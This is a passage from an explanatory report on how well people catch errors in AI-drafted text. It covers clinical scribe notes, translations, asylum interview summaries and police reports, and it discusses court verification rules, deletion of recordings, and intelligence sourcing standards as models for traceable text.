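accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2d − 1)

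The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, so d, the share of wrong answers they caught, is about 41%. They were still as confident in their judgements as the other groups. They rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the group with the whole article and 4.3 for the group with paragraphs.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness, and would hide more of it in professional text, where errors are rarer. If only 3% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with explanations would have been right 96% of the time and the group with the whole article 90%. The explanations would have seemed to work best, even though they led people to miss most of the errors.

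The group that saw three paragraphs rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the correct ones, so part of its apparent advantage may come from being more suspicious of answers in general. Short extracts may also be a poor basis for judging complex answers. When answers listed or summarised several points, participants judged them more accurately with the whole article than with explanations or the three paragraphs, though only the difference from explanations was statistically significant.

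Irons and colleagues argue that software makes people less attentive when it recommends a verdict than when it finds evidence and leaves the decision to them. The experiment's results are consistent with that argument, but its design put explanations at a disadvantage because the model had to defend wrong answers and participants couldn't look at the article. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might mislead fewer people.

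The participants were not specialists and had little at stake. A doctor would recognise some errors that a layperson would miss. But a doctor reading mostly correct notes has less reason to keep looking than someone who has just found several wrong answers.

### Links from a summary to the record

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested software that makes the evidence for a summary easier to find without rating the summary's accuracy. It shows the summary beside the medical note it came from. When the reader points at a phrase in the summary, the software highlights the matching passage in the note.

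Twenty people, most of them from a patients' advisory council, answered questions about notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained real errors. Each person had the links for half of the questions. Any number of the five options could be correct, so a guess had about a 3% chance of being right.

With the links, people answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.5% without them. They took an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Confidence was about the same either way, so people without the links had little sense that they were usually wrong. When the summaries contained no errors, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

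The 12.5% catch rate suggests that having the source on the same screen is not enough if the reader has to find the relevant passage. The rate may not apply to ordinary reading, because the team designed the questions to be tricky.

GPT-4 generated the links, and they needed checking because a wrong link could make an unsupported claim look supported. Of the 159 links that medical experts reviewed, 129 were completely correct, 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong.

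The software can also highlight every passage in the note that the summary covers. Unhighlighted text is missing from the summary, so the highlighting might help a signer find omissions, but Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% came from

*For the record* is more reassuring. It reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognised notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which covered 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016.

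Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation. A professional transcriptionist then edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

| Version of the notes | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
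| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

*For the record* does not mention the transcriptionists, who made most of the improvement. They cut clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the rest by about half, from 41 to 21. This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because a professional editor had already missed the errors that reached them. But a doctor who signs an AI scribe's note usually has no transcriptionist to edit it first.

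Whether professionals catch an error also depends on how plausible it looks. Speech recognition often produces text that is obviously wrong, as when "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated". An allergy invented by a language model looks like any other allergy, so physicians may well find fewer than half of such errors.

Some errors in the dictated notes were just as easy to miss. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. Missing words made up 35% of the errors in the software's drafts and 41% in the signed notes, which suggests that reviewers caught them slightly less often than other errors.

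Even careful reviewers with plenty of time miss errors. Two trained annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, separately checked 33 of the notes against the reference transcriptions. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were caught by both. Most of the errors that only one of them caught were minor changes to ordinary words, but 32 concerned clinical information.

The physicians also took a median of nearly a day, and an average of more than four days, to sign a note after the transcriptionist returned it. By then, a physician may no longer remember a detail well enough to notice that it is wrong.

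### Whether checking uses up the time that drafting saves

A drafting tool saves time only if

time to write the text unaided > time to get the draft + time to check it + time to correct it

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that careful checking can cancel out the benefit of using a language model, which he calls the "verification-value paradox." Professionals have to check more thoroughly when an error could do more harm, so a tool may save the least time where accuracy matters most.

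Some measured times support this argument. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked physicians to validate summaries of about 150 words against notes of about 300 words. Physicians typically spent 10 to 25 minutes on each pair, which included checking the links and proposing corrections. A physician could probably write a summary of that length in less time.

Ordinary review is much quicker. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a scribe's draft. That may well be less time than writing the note would take, but it is too short to replay a 15-minute consultation.

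Clinicians' experience with drafted replies to patients is also mixed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies. In the study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, 52 primary care physicians who received AI drafts spent 21.8% more time reading messages, according to ZME Science, while their time spent replying did not fall significantly.

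Clinicians also ignore most of these drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had extra text to look through. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

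This reluctance is partly reassuring because it shows that clinicians don't approve every draft they are given. In a study the review covers, Afshar and colleagues found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts unedited or lightly edited. But clinicians may reject a draft for its tone or length, so low use doesn't show that they catch unsupported claims.

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Bitterman, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2024) that human oversight is essential but "isn't a single solution", because clinicians who rely more on the models could miss dangerous errors in the drafts.

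One good reply to the paradox is that a tool can be worthwhile even if it saves no time. Garcia and colleagues, also covered by the review, found no change in the time 162 clinicians spent on messages, but the clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. Another is that better tools speed up checking. Links reduced the time per question by more than a third in the *Traceable Text* study, and people in the CSIRO experiment judged answers faster with three paragraphs than with the whole article.

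The best evidence of actual time savings comes from AI scribes. Most of the before-and-after studies in *For the record* found that clinicians spent less time on notes, although few had a control group. In a trial of two commercial scribes, only one outperformed usual care, and the savings were modest. These figures should include the time clinicians spent reviewing drafts in the record system. They don't show whether that review was thorough, and skimming would make the savings look larger.

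The paradox therefore probably applies most strongly when the signer has to read a long source from the beginning, such as the trial record in an appeal. It is weaker when the signer already knows the source or can find the right passage quickly. For example, a doctor can check the note from a call with little effort right after the call.

### What signers must certify

Courts have responded to invented citations with rules that require checking. On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation in a filing prepared with AI. The rule takes effect at the start of 2027. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that if a filer violates the rule, the court can disregard the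 affected argument, strike out the document or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine the filer or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees.

The more detailed September proposal required a person to check that the authorities existed, the quotations were correct, and the references and legal analysis were reliable, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The court's clerk acknowledged that lawyers already had to verify their filings but said some were not doing so. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had abandoned a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that the existing rules were enough.

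Many rules focus on cited legal authorities. Florida's amended Rule 2.515 requires lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026). In *Ayinde* (2025), England's High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

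Other courts have gone further. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule that also covers evidence produced by AI tools. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires someone responsible for the document to verify every part that AI wrote or changed. That would include a summary of testimony like the one that went wrong in the New Mexico murder appeal. The Santa Clara County Superior Court in California requires people to review AI output for completeness as well as accuracy, so its rule also covers omissions.

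Courts differ on who must do the checking. A federal judge in Colorado requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) lets either the filer or another person review the AI's wording. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) describes a stricter requirement that the lawyer check the citations personally.

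Few rules explain how to check, but *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), from the Shawnee County District Court in Kansas, tells filers to use printed law reports, traditional legal databases or other reliable means. That should rule out asking the chatbot whether its own citation is real, as the lawyer in *Mata* did.

Health services rely more on assessing the software before staff use it. Under NHS England's guidance, introducing an AI scribe safely requires a risk assessment, and a clinician then reviews and approves each note. A risk assessment can identify the errors a scribe tends to make, but it can't show whether a tired clinician will catch them.

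### Where a duty to verify works

A duty to verify is most useful when checking is easy but people neglect it. Invented cases are the clearest example, because the other side can search for them too, so the threat of a fine gives the lawyer a good reason to look. Other errors demand more from the signer and are less likely to come to anyone else's attention:

| Error | How the signer can find it | Who else might notice |
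| --- | --- | --- |
| A case that doesn't exist | Search for it | Opposing lawyers or the court |
| A real case that the brief misdescribes | Read the judgment | Opposing lawyers or the court, if they read it |
| Testimony that a witness never gave | Search the trial record | Anyone with the record |
| An allergy the patient never mentioned | Replay the call or remember it | The patient, if the patient sees the note |
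| Advice missing from the note | Compare the whole call with the note | The patient, if the patient remembers the advice |

Lawyers can meet a duty to check that cases exist, and courts can usually tell when they haven't. It is also reasonable to require lawyers to check that cases and testimony are described accurately, although this takes much more reading and may remove most of the time saved. A signature on a clinical note shows who is responsible for its errors but is little evidence that anyone compared the note with the call.

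A stricter duty might make doctors more careful, but careful doctors would still miss some errors. Suppose doctors sign 1,000 AI-written notes of 20 sentences each. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, the notes would contain about 129 major errors. If the doctors caught half of them, as the physicians did with the clinically significant errors left in their dictated notes, about 65 would remain. The true number could be higher or lower, because those physicians were reviewing a different kind of text. The doctors would have to catch more than 99% of the major errors to leave only one, and none of these experiments found a catch rate close to that.

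A duty to verify would be more useful if it specified which claims to check and how. A hospital could require the signer to replay the relevant part of the recording for every allergy, drug dose and test result. Software could find those passages and record whether the signer opened them. These checks would probably have taken a minute or two and exposed both errors in the telephone note, but not the missing ambulance advice. The hospital would have had to keep the recording until the doctor signed.

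## Why some readers cannot consult the source, and what that does to errors

A hospital doctor who reads the telephone note later can't remember the call, as the doctor who signed it can, and by then there may be no recording. Readers may be unable to check a source for five reasons: nobody kept it, they aren't allowed to open it, it is too long to read in time, it is in a language they don't know, or it costs money. In each case, they can judge only whether the text looks right.

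### Recordings that nobody keeps

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in June 2026, allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript of a consultation once a professional has approved the summary, or to keep both for longer to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy. The wording it suggests for clinicians to use with patients is more definite: the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate."

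Some products delete the audio even sooner. Heidi Health, which makes an AI scribe, normally deletes it as soon as the transcript is ready, and keeps the transcript until the user deletes it or it reaches a deletion date the user has set. West Herts Hospitals' *Ambient voice technology*, a leaflet for patients about Heidi's scribe, says that nobody keeps audio recordings. Outside medicine, ChatGPT's meeting recorder also deletes audio immediately after transcription, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*.

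A transcript can't replace the audio if the transcription software made an error. Suppose the software transcribed a patient's inaudible answer about allergies as "aspirin", and the note then listed an aspirin allergy. A checker that compared the note with the transcript would accept the false allergy because the transcript supports it. Only the audio could show that the answer was unclear.

Privacy is a good reason to delete recordings, because a consultation contains far more private detail than its note. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, who use a scribe that records whole appointments. They couldn't tell patients how long the company stored the recordings or who had access, because nobody had told them. But deleting a recording at sign-off assumes that the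 signer has found the errors, and the physicians who reviewed dictated notes missed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them.

### Transcripts that only one person can open

Sometimes the source still exists but the reader isn't allowed to see it. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot records nurses' speech and uses it to chart measurements such as temperature and fluid intake. According to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, the company keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, but nurses can't play the audio. Only the nurse who made a recording can open its transcript, and only during the same shift. After filing the values, the nurse can no longer use the feature that links each one to its place in the transcript.

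The nurse's manager can't open the transcript either, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025). So for most of the 90 days, a transcript may exist that no one treating the patient can read, although a few Microsoft employees can in limited circumstances. Intelligence files, legally privileged documents and records at another hospital create the same difficulty, because the person who has to act on the summary hasn't read the source, although someone else has.

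### Asylum interviews too long to read in time

Officials at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. In 2024 the department tested a language model that summarises them. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with summaries reviewed each transcript 23 minutes, or 32%, faster than a comparison group. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72.

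Specialists checked every summary before the officials received it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The remaining summaries gave no page references, so an official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it. Of the 26 officials who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the officials in the trial saw only summaries that had passed an expert check, so this is weak evidence that wider use is safe. The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 without checking every summary in the same way.

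Later figures come from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a six-month investigation by a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. At the first check, 22% failed. Reviewers then re-examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

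Both rates are higher than the 9% in the trial, but the tests may not be comparable. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's rule that a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for consistency. Reviewers also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't make it fail. The trial's 9% explicitly included summaries with missing information, so the later checks may be more lenient about omissions.

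The minister then responsible stated in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that these officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, so officially they do consult the source. Illingworth objects that officials would have spent the 23 minutes saved reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is probably too strong. Officials described the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows a case may use it to find the right page faster or skip a second reading.

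Still, officials are under pressure to work fast. Electronic Immigration Network reports that inspectors who examined asylum casework in the second half of 2025 partly blamed the drive for productivity for a fall in the quality of decisions. An official short of time may read the transcript less closely where the summary seems clear.

The claimant is best placed to spot an error, because they know what was said in the interview. But according to Open Rights Group, the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it uses AI to summarise their cases. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the department replied that the tools only assist trained caseworkers and promised to publish updated evaluations. In October 2026 the borders inspector was considering an investigation.

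### Translations that the reader cannot compare

Sometimes neither the person who provides a machine translation nor the person who receives it can check it against the source. When an American emergency doctor gives a Chinese-speaking patient translated instructions, the doctor can read the English source but not the translation, and the patient can read only the translation.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether physicians could detect harmful errors in translations they could not read. In the study, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. Bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate and how much harm any errors could do.

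Thirty of the physicians saw an automatic rating of each translation's quality. The other 35 saw a backtranslation, in which Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English. The results for four of the sentences were:

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with a rating | Right decision with a backtranslation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
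| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 37% | 91% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 53% | 94% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin for pain | Mild | 23% | 31% |

Backtranslation exposed more of the dangerous errors, probably because it gave the doctors something they could compare with the source. They had to take the rating on trust, and it placed two of the nine riskiest translations in its best category. But the rating improved the doctors' decisions more overall, mostly by helping them accept good translations.

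Neither aid helped much with the aspirin sentence. Backtranslation can hide an error if translating the text back into the original language happens to undo it, though it isn't clear that this happened here. Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences prone to translation errors, and translation software has since improved, so these results don't show how often patients now receive dangerous translations.

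*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied readers in the patient's position. At a museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. They read each of her messages with an English translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes instead of the decorated floor she meant.

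Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish gave no sign of noticing either, although other English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences without seeing the Spanish. Many relied on a translation because they couldn't assess it, even if they didn't assume it was correct. The group was small, so some of them may have noticed errors without the study detecting it.

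### Books that cost money and take days to read

A paywall is the easiest barrier to remove, but it still prevents outsiders from checking a text. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) evaluated 130 model-written summaries of 26 recent works of fiction. They bought the books but couldn't release the text because of copyright. They published the summaries, their verdicts and the quotations that supported them. Anyone who wants to repeat the whole check has to buy and read the books.

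Reading was also the main obstacle for Kim and colleagues. The books averaged roughly 90,000 words (about 121,000 tokens), and paying people to read them just to check summaries would have cost too much. They instead hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure, and chose books published in 2023 or 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, even with the full text at hand.

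One false claim shows why the judges had to know the story. According to a summary, a mother discovers that another character has sold her daughter's manuscript, and confronts her. The scene never happens in the book, though a reader might well expect it. Someone who hadn't read the book would have no reason to doubt the summary, and couldn't disprove it by searching for a single passage. Judges had to reason indirectly from the story to refute about half of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed.

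They also asked language models to judge the claims. Without any text from the book, the models did extremely badly. The best result, from Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, was an F1 score of only 58.2 out of 100 for finding unfaithful claims. Newer models would probably do much better with the book, but no model can reliably check a claim about a private or unfamiliar source that it hasn't seen.

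The short quotations that people had selected as evidence helped the models less than longer passages or the whole book did. Some of the human judges also found it hard to choose quotations, because they knew from the book as a whole whether a claim was true. A few quoted lines may therefore not be enough for a reader to verify a broad claim.

### What a reader can still notice

A reader without the source can still catch three kinds of error:

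- **Contradictions within the text.** A note may list "no known allergies" in one section and an aspirin allergy in another.
- **Impossible values.** A living patient can't have a body temperature of 73°C, and a note can't record an appointment that hasn't happened yet.
- **Conflicts with what the reader knows.** A cardiologist knows that a heart scan can't rule out an eye infection, and Rebecca Green knew that she had never taken psychedelic mushrooms.

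Plausible invented details pass all of these tests because they often match what an experienced reader expects. In the Taiwanese handover system, for example, a model supplied an average body temperature, which would have looked ordinary to a nurse on the next shift. Omissions are even harder to notice, unless the text mentions something it never explains.

Some evidence suggests that readers could find more than this. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) analysed 333 reported translation errors and classed 325 (98%) as identifiable from the translation alone. Translation errors often leave traces, such as a word that makes no sense in its context.

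But that analysis concerned errors somebody had already reported, so it is weak evidence about fluent mistakes that nobody spotted. People can also miss a visible error, as the museum visitors did. Six of the eight errors that required the original text were major. An invented allergy is more like those eight, because the sentence containing it looks normal.

### How many errors reach a decision

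A short calculation shows how much the loss of the source could matter. Suppose a text has n claims and each has a probability p of being unsupported. A checker detects a share c of the errors, and someone with access to the source corrects them. The reader then catches a share r of the errors that remain. The expected number that reach a decision is

errors reaching a decision = n × p × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

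A text with 40 claims, of which 3% are unsupported, contains 1.2 errors on average. A checker that detects 67% of errors, as the decision models in GauntletScore did on a standard benchmark, leaves about 0.40 errors.

The values of r are assumptions, and the 0.05 for a reader without the source is a guess. The 0.5 for a reader with the source is close to what the physicians achieved with dictated notes, although people in other experiments caught far fewer errors.

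| Reader | Assumed r | Checker's detection rate, c | Errors reaching a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the source | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Without the source | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Without the source | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

When readers lose access to the source, the number of errors almost doubles, from about 20 to 38 per 100 texts. To bring it back to about 20, the checker would have to detect about 83% of errors, catching half of those it now misses. The full GauntletScore system detected 77% and raised more false alarms than its decision models.

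The guess of 0.05 has little effect on the result, since a reader who caught nothing would let through 0.40 errors per text instead of 0.38. The assumption about the reader with the source matters much more. In the *Traceable Text* study, people without links answered 12.5% of questions correctly. If the reader with the source caught only that share of errors, about 0.35 per text would get through, nearly as many as without the source.

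The formula also treats r as the share of the *remaining* errors that the reader catches. That share equals the reader's overall catch rate only if the checker and the reader miss errors independently. If they don't, the result can change a great deal:

| Which errors the reader catches | Reader who catches 50% of all errors | Reader who catches 5% of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random share, independent of the checker | 0.20 | 0.38 |
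| Only ones the checker also catches | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| As many as possible of those the checker misses | 0 | 0.34 |

A reader who misses the same errors as the checker adds no protection, even with the source. This is plausible because both may accept an invented detail that fits the rest of the text. A person with the source helps most by catching errors the checker misses.

These figures exclude omissions. They also hold only if someone corrects every error the checker flags. A hospital doctor who receives only the flags, without corrections, can't tell the real errors from the false alarms.

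### The aspirin line in hospital

Suppose the patient from the telephone call arrives at hospital that night with severe chest pain. The hospital doctor reads "ECG performed today" and finds no tracing. This error will probably do little harm, because hospitals routinely record a new ECG for patients with chest pain.

"Allergic to aspirin" is more dangerous because nothing about it looks odd. The doctor can ask the patient, who may be too ill to answer or may reply, "I don't think so." A cautious doctor with a vague answer and a signed record might withhold the drug. The recording of the patient's call could settle the matter, but the surgery may have deleted it when the first doctor signed the note. If the hospital phones that doctor, he or she may have forgotten the patient's call and may just read the note aloud.

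The hospital doctor then writes, "Aspirin withheld because of allergy." The discharge letter repeats this, and the family doctor's surgery adds the allergy to its permanent list. Each new document makes the claim look better established, although nobody has checked it. A later reader may even take the decision to withhold aspirin as confirmation, assuming that the hospital had investigated the allergy.

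Suppose one allergy entry in ten is false. If three clinicians each record the allergy independently, all three entries will be false only about once in a thousand cases. If two of the entries are copied from the first, all three will be false one time in ten. A reader who sees only the three documents may not be able to tell whether the entries were copied.

Copying can also remove signs that software wrote the original line. NHS England recommends that letters state when a scribe helped write them, but a clinician who copies one allergy into a new letter has little reason to copy that statement too. Dragon Copilot treats values from a recording like any others once a nurse has filed them. An auditor can look up where a value came from, but a busy doctor is unlikely to.

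Correcting the first note is no longer enough. NHS England warns that organisations must also correct any other records that contain the wrong information, which means finding every copy. Automatic checking won't necessarily help, because the false allergy is now part of the source. If a language model summarises the patient's record a year later and includes the aspirin allergy, a checker will find several documents that support the claim and mark it as faithful.

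## What a text must contain when its reader cannot check it

A hospital doctor who has only the note of a telephone call needs it to include whatever they would have learned from the recording. Intelligence analysts, hospital doctors and police officers have long written for readers who cannot check the source, and their rules are a useful guide to what such a text should contain.

### Dates, names and gaps

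Even if "ECG performed today" were true, it would become misleading once someone copied it into a letter, because "today" would then mean a different date. Each line should therefore name the people and dates it depends on. Automatic checkers add the same kind of context to a claim before searching for evidence. These details have to come from the source, but one commercial scribe invented a date for "yesterday".

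The aspirin line came from a gap in the recording. Deleting it would remove the error, but the hospital doctor still wouldn't know whether the patient had no allergies, nobody had asked, or the answer was lost. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends recording a patient's drug allergy status as "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". "Unable to ascertain" is the right entry for this call, and it would prompt the next doctor to ask again.

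Police software already marks some gaps. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), it puts a bracketed "INSERT" statement where the audio lacks necessary information, and officers can't submit a report until they have dealt with every such statement. But EFF, an American digital rights organisation, points out that an officer can quickly delete them. The reader then has no sign that anything was missing. It would be safer to make the officer either supply the information or write "not known".

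### What someone saw, said or concluded

Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, argues that AI errors make it hard to tell what a clinician observed, inferred or verified. "No shortness of breath" could mean that the patient denied it, that the doctor heard none over the telephone, or that the software added a standard phrase. A reader can judge the statement only if the text shows which of these happened.

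Police reports have the same problem. EFF gives the example of a report stating that someone "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or Draft One, which doesn't process the video, may have assumed it from the audio. Adding "the officer saw" or "the witness said" could make the source clear. If only the software drew the conclusion, the signer should delete the sentence unless they are willing to adopt it.

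Sometimes the reader needs the exact words. People say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and EFF asks whether Draft One would treat this as agreement or even a confession. A report that says "Asked whether he had been there, he answered 'yeah'" lets a lawyer see that the meaning is uncertain, which would not be clear from "He admitted being there." The question should be included because even a genuine quotation can mislead without its context. Someone should also check the quotation against the audio, because an automatic transcript may be wrong.

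### How intelligence reports describe their sources

Intelligence analysts write for officials who often can't see the underlying material. The National Intelligence University traces the current American standards for analysts to the 9/11 attacks and a flawed intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction. Congress then required reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty in their reports.

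The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules in two directives. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote wherever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source. An endnote is of little use to someone who can't open the document, so the directive also provides for two kinds of description:

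- A *source descriptor* covers the quality of one source. It may mention the source's age, completeness, access to the events, motives or possible deception.
- A *source summary statement* covers all the sources together. It describes their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most, and where they confirm or contradict one another.

Analysts should also cite the most original usable source. In the case of the copied aspirin allergy, the discharge letter would have to cite the telephone call instead of the hospital note that repeated it, so a later reader could see that all the documents depended on one recording.

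ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, covers the analysis itself. Analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Where an assumption fills an important gap, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They also have to use fixed terms for probability:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
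| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence, which refers to the basis for the judgement. An analyst with excellent sources might have high confidence that a government has a roughly even chance of falling. Another might call its fall very likely but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one untested informant. To prevent confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

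According to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of ICD 203 didn't define confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version explains what confidence can be based on, but still doesn't define "high confidence". The directives show what experienced organisations think a reader needs, but they aren't evidence that readers make better decisions when they get it.

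A scale of likelihood is less useful in a clinical note, which mostly reports things that have already happened. "The answer is inaudible" is also more informative than "low confidence", because the hospital doctor can see from it what went wrong and how to fix it.

### Discharge summaries

Hospitals write discharge summaries mainly for family doctors who weren't there. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has long required six components: the reason for admission, the significant findings, the treatment, the patient's condition at discharge, the instructions given, and the physician's signature. England's standard for electronic discharge summaries has headings for allergies, the person completing the record, and the advice given to the patient.

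Fixed headings mainly help prevent omissions. An empty "advice given" section might have reminded the doctor who took the call to add the advice about the ambulance. But a summary can have text under every heading and still contain a false allergy, because the headings don't require the writer to give a source for each statement. They may also encourage a model to invent something for an empty section.

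### What police software keeps of the first draft

Someone who has the source also needs to check the text and record that they did. Such a record is hard to make meaningful, as police reports show. *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (Daily Press, 2026) reports that some short-staffed departments in Michigan were using or considering Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, in October 2026. Axon claims that the tool halves the time needed to write a report.

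The program transcribes the recording soon after the officer stops filming. The officer selects the type of incident and can type or dictate extra details, which the software combines with the transcript to produce a narrative. Axon describes several safeguards:

- A department can have the software plant obvious errors, which the officer must remove before submitting the report.
- It can require officers to change a minimum amount of the text.
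- Officers must sign a statement, which departments can reword. By default, it confirms that they reviewed the report in detail and that it matches their recollection.

These measures encourage officers to read the draft, but none requires them to compare it with the recording. An officer can spot an obvious planted error without playing any audio. A minimum number of changes shows that the officer typed something, but it applies even when the draft is accurate. The standard statement relies on the officer's memory, which is a real source for someone who was there but is unreliable for exact words. EFF also reports that a software bug let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

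Draft One didn't save its first draft of a report, which was EFF's main criticism, published in July 2025. Once an officer had edited the text, nobody could tell which parts the software had written. Supervisors also couldn't measure how often officers corrected mistakes. Some police departments couldn't list the reports written with the software. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure it required in each one.

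An Axon product manager said that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official argued that nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they write in a word processor. The company added, in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that officers remain fully responsible for the content and that police have traditionally saved only the final report.

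EFF replied that a word processor records the thinking of one person, while a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. That seems right, because an officer can explain a mistake in their own early draft but can't explain why a model wrote a sentence, and may not remember whether it did. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any reports written with AI help.

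Axon may have changed its position. The contents page of its May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that departments can keep first drafts. But in one version of the product, an unfinished draft still exists only in the officer's browser tab.

### The California and Utah laws

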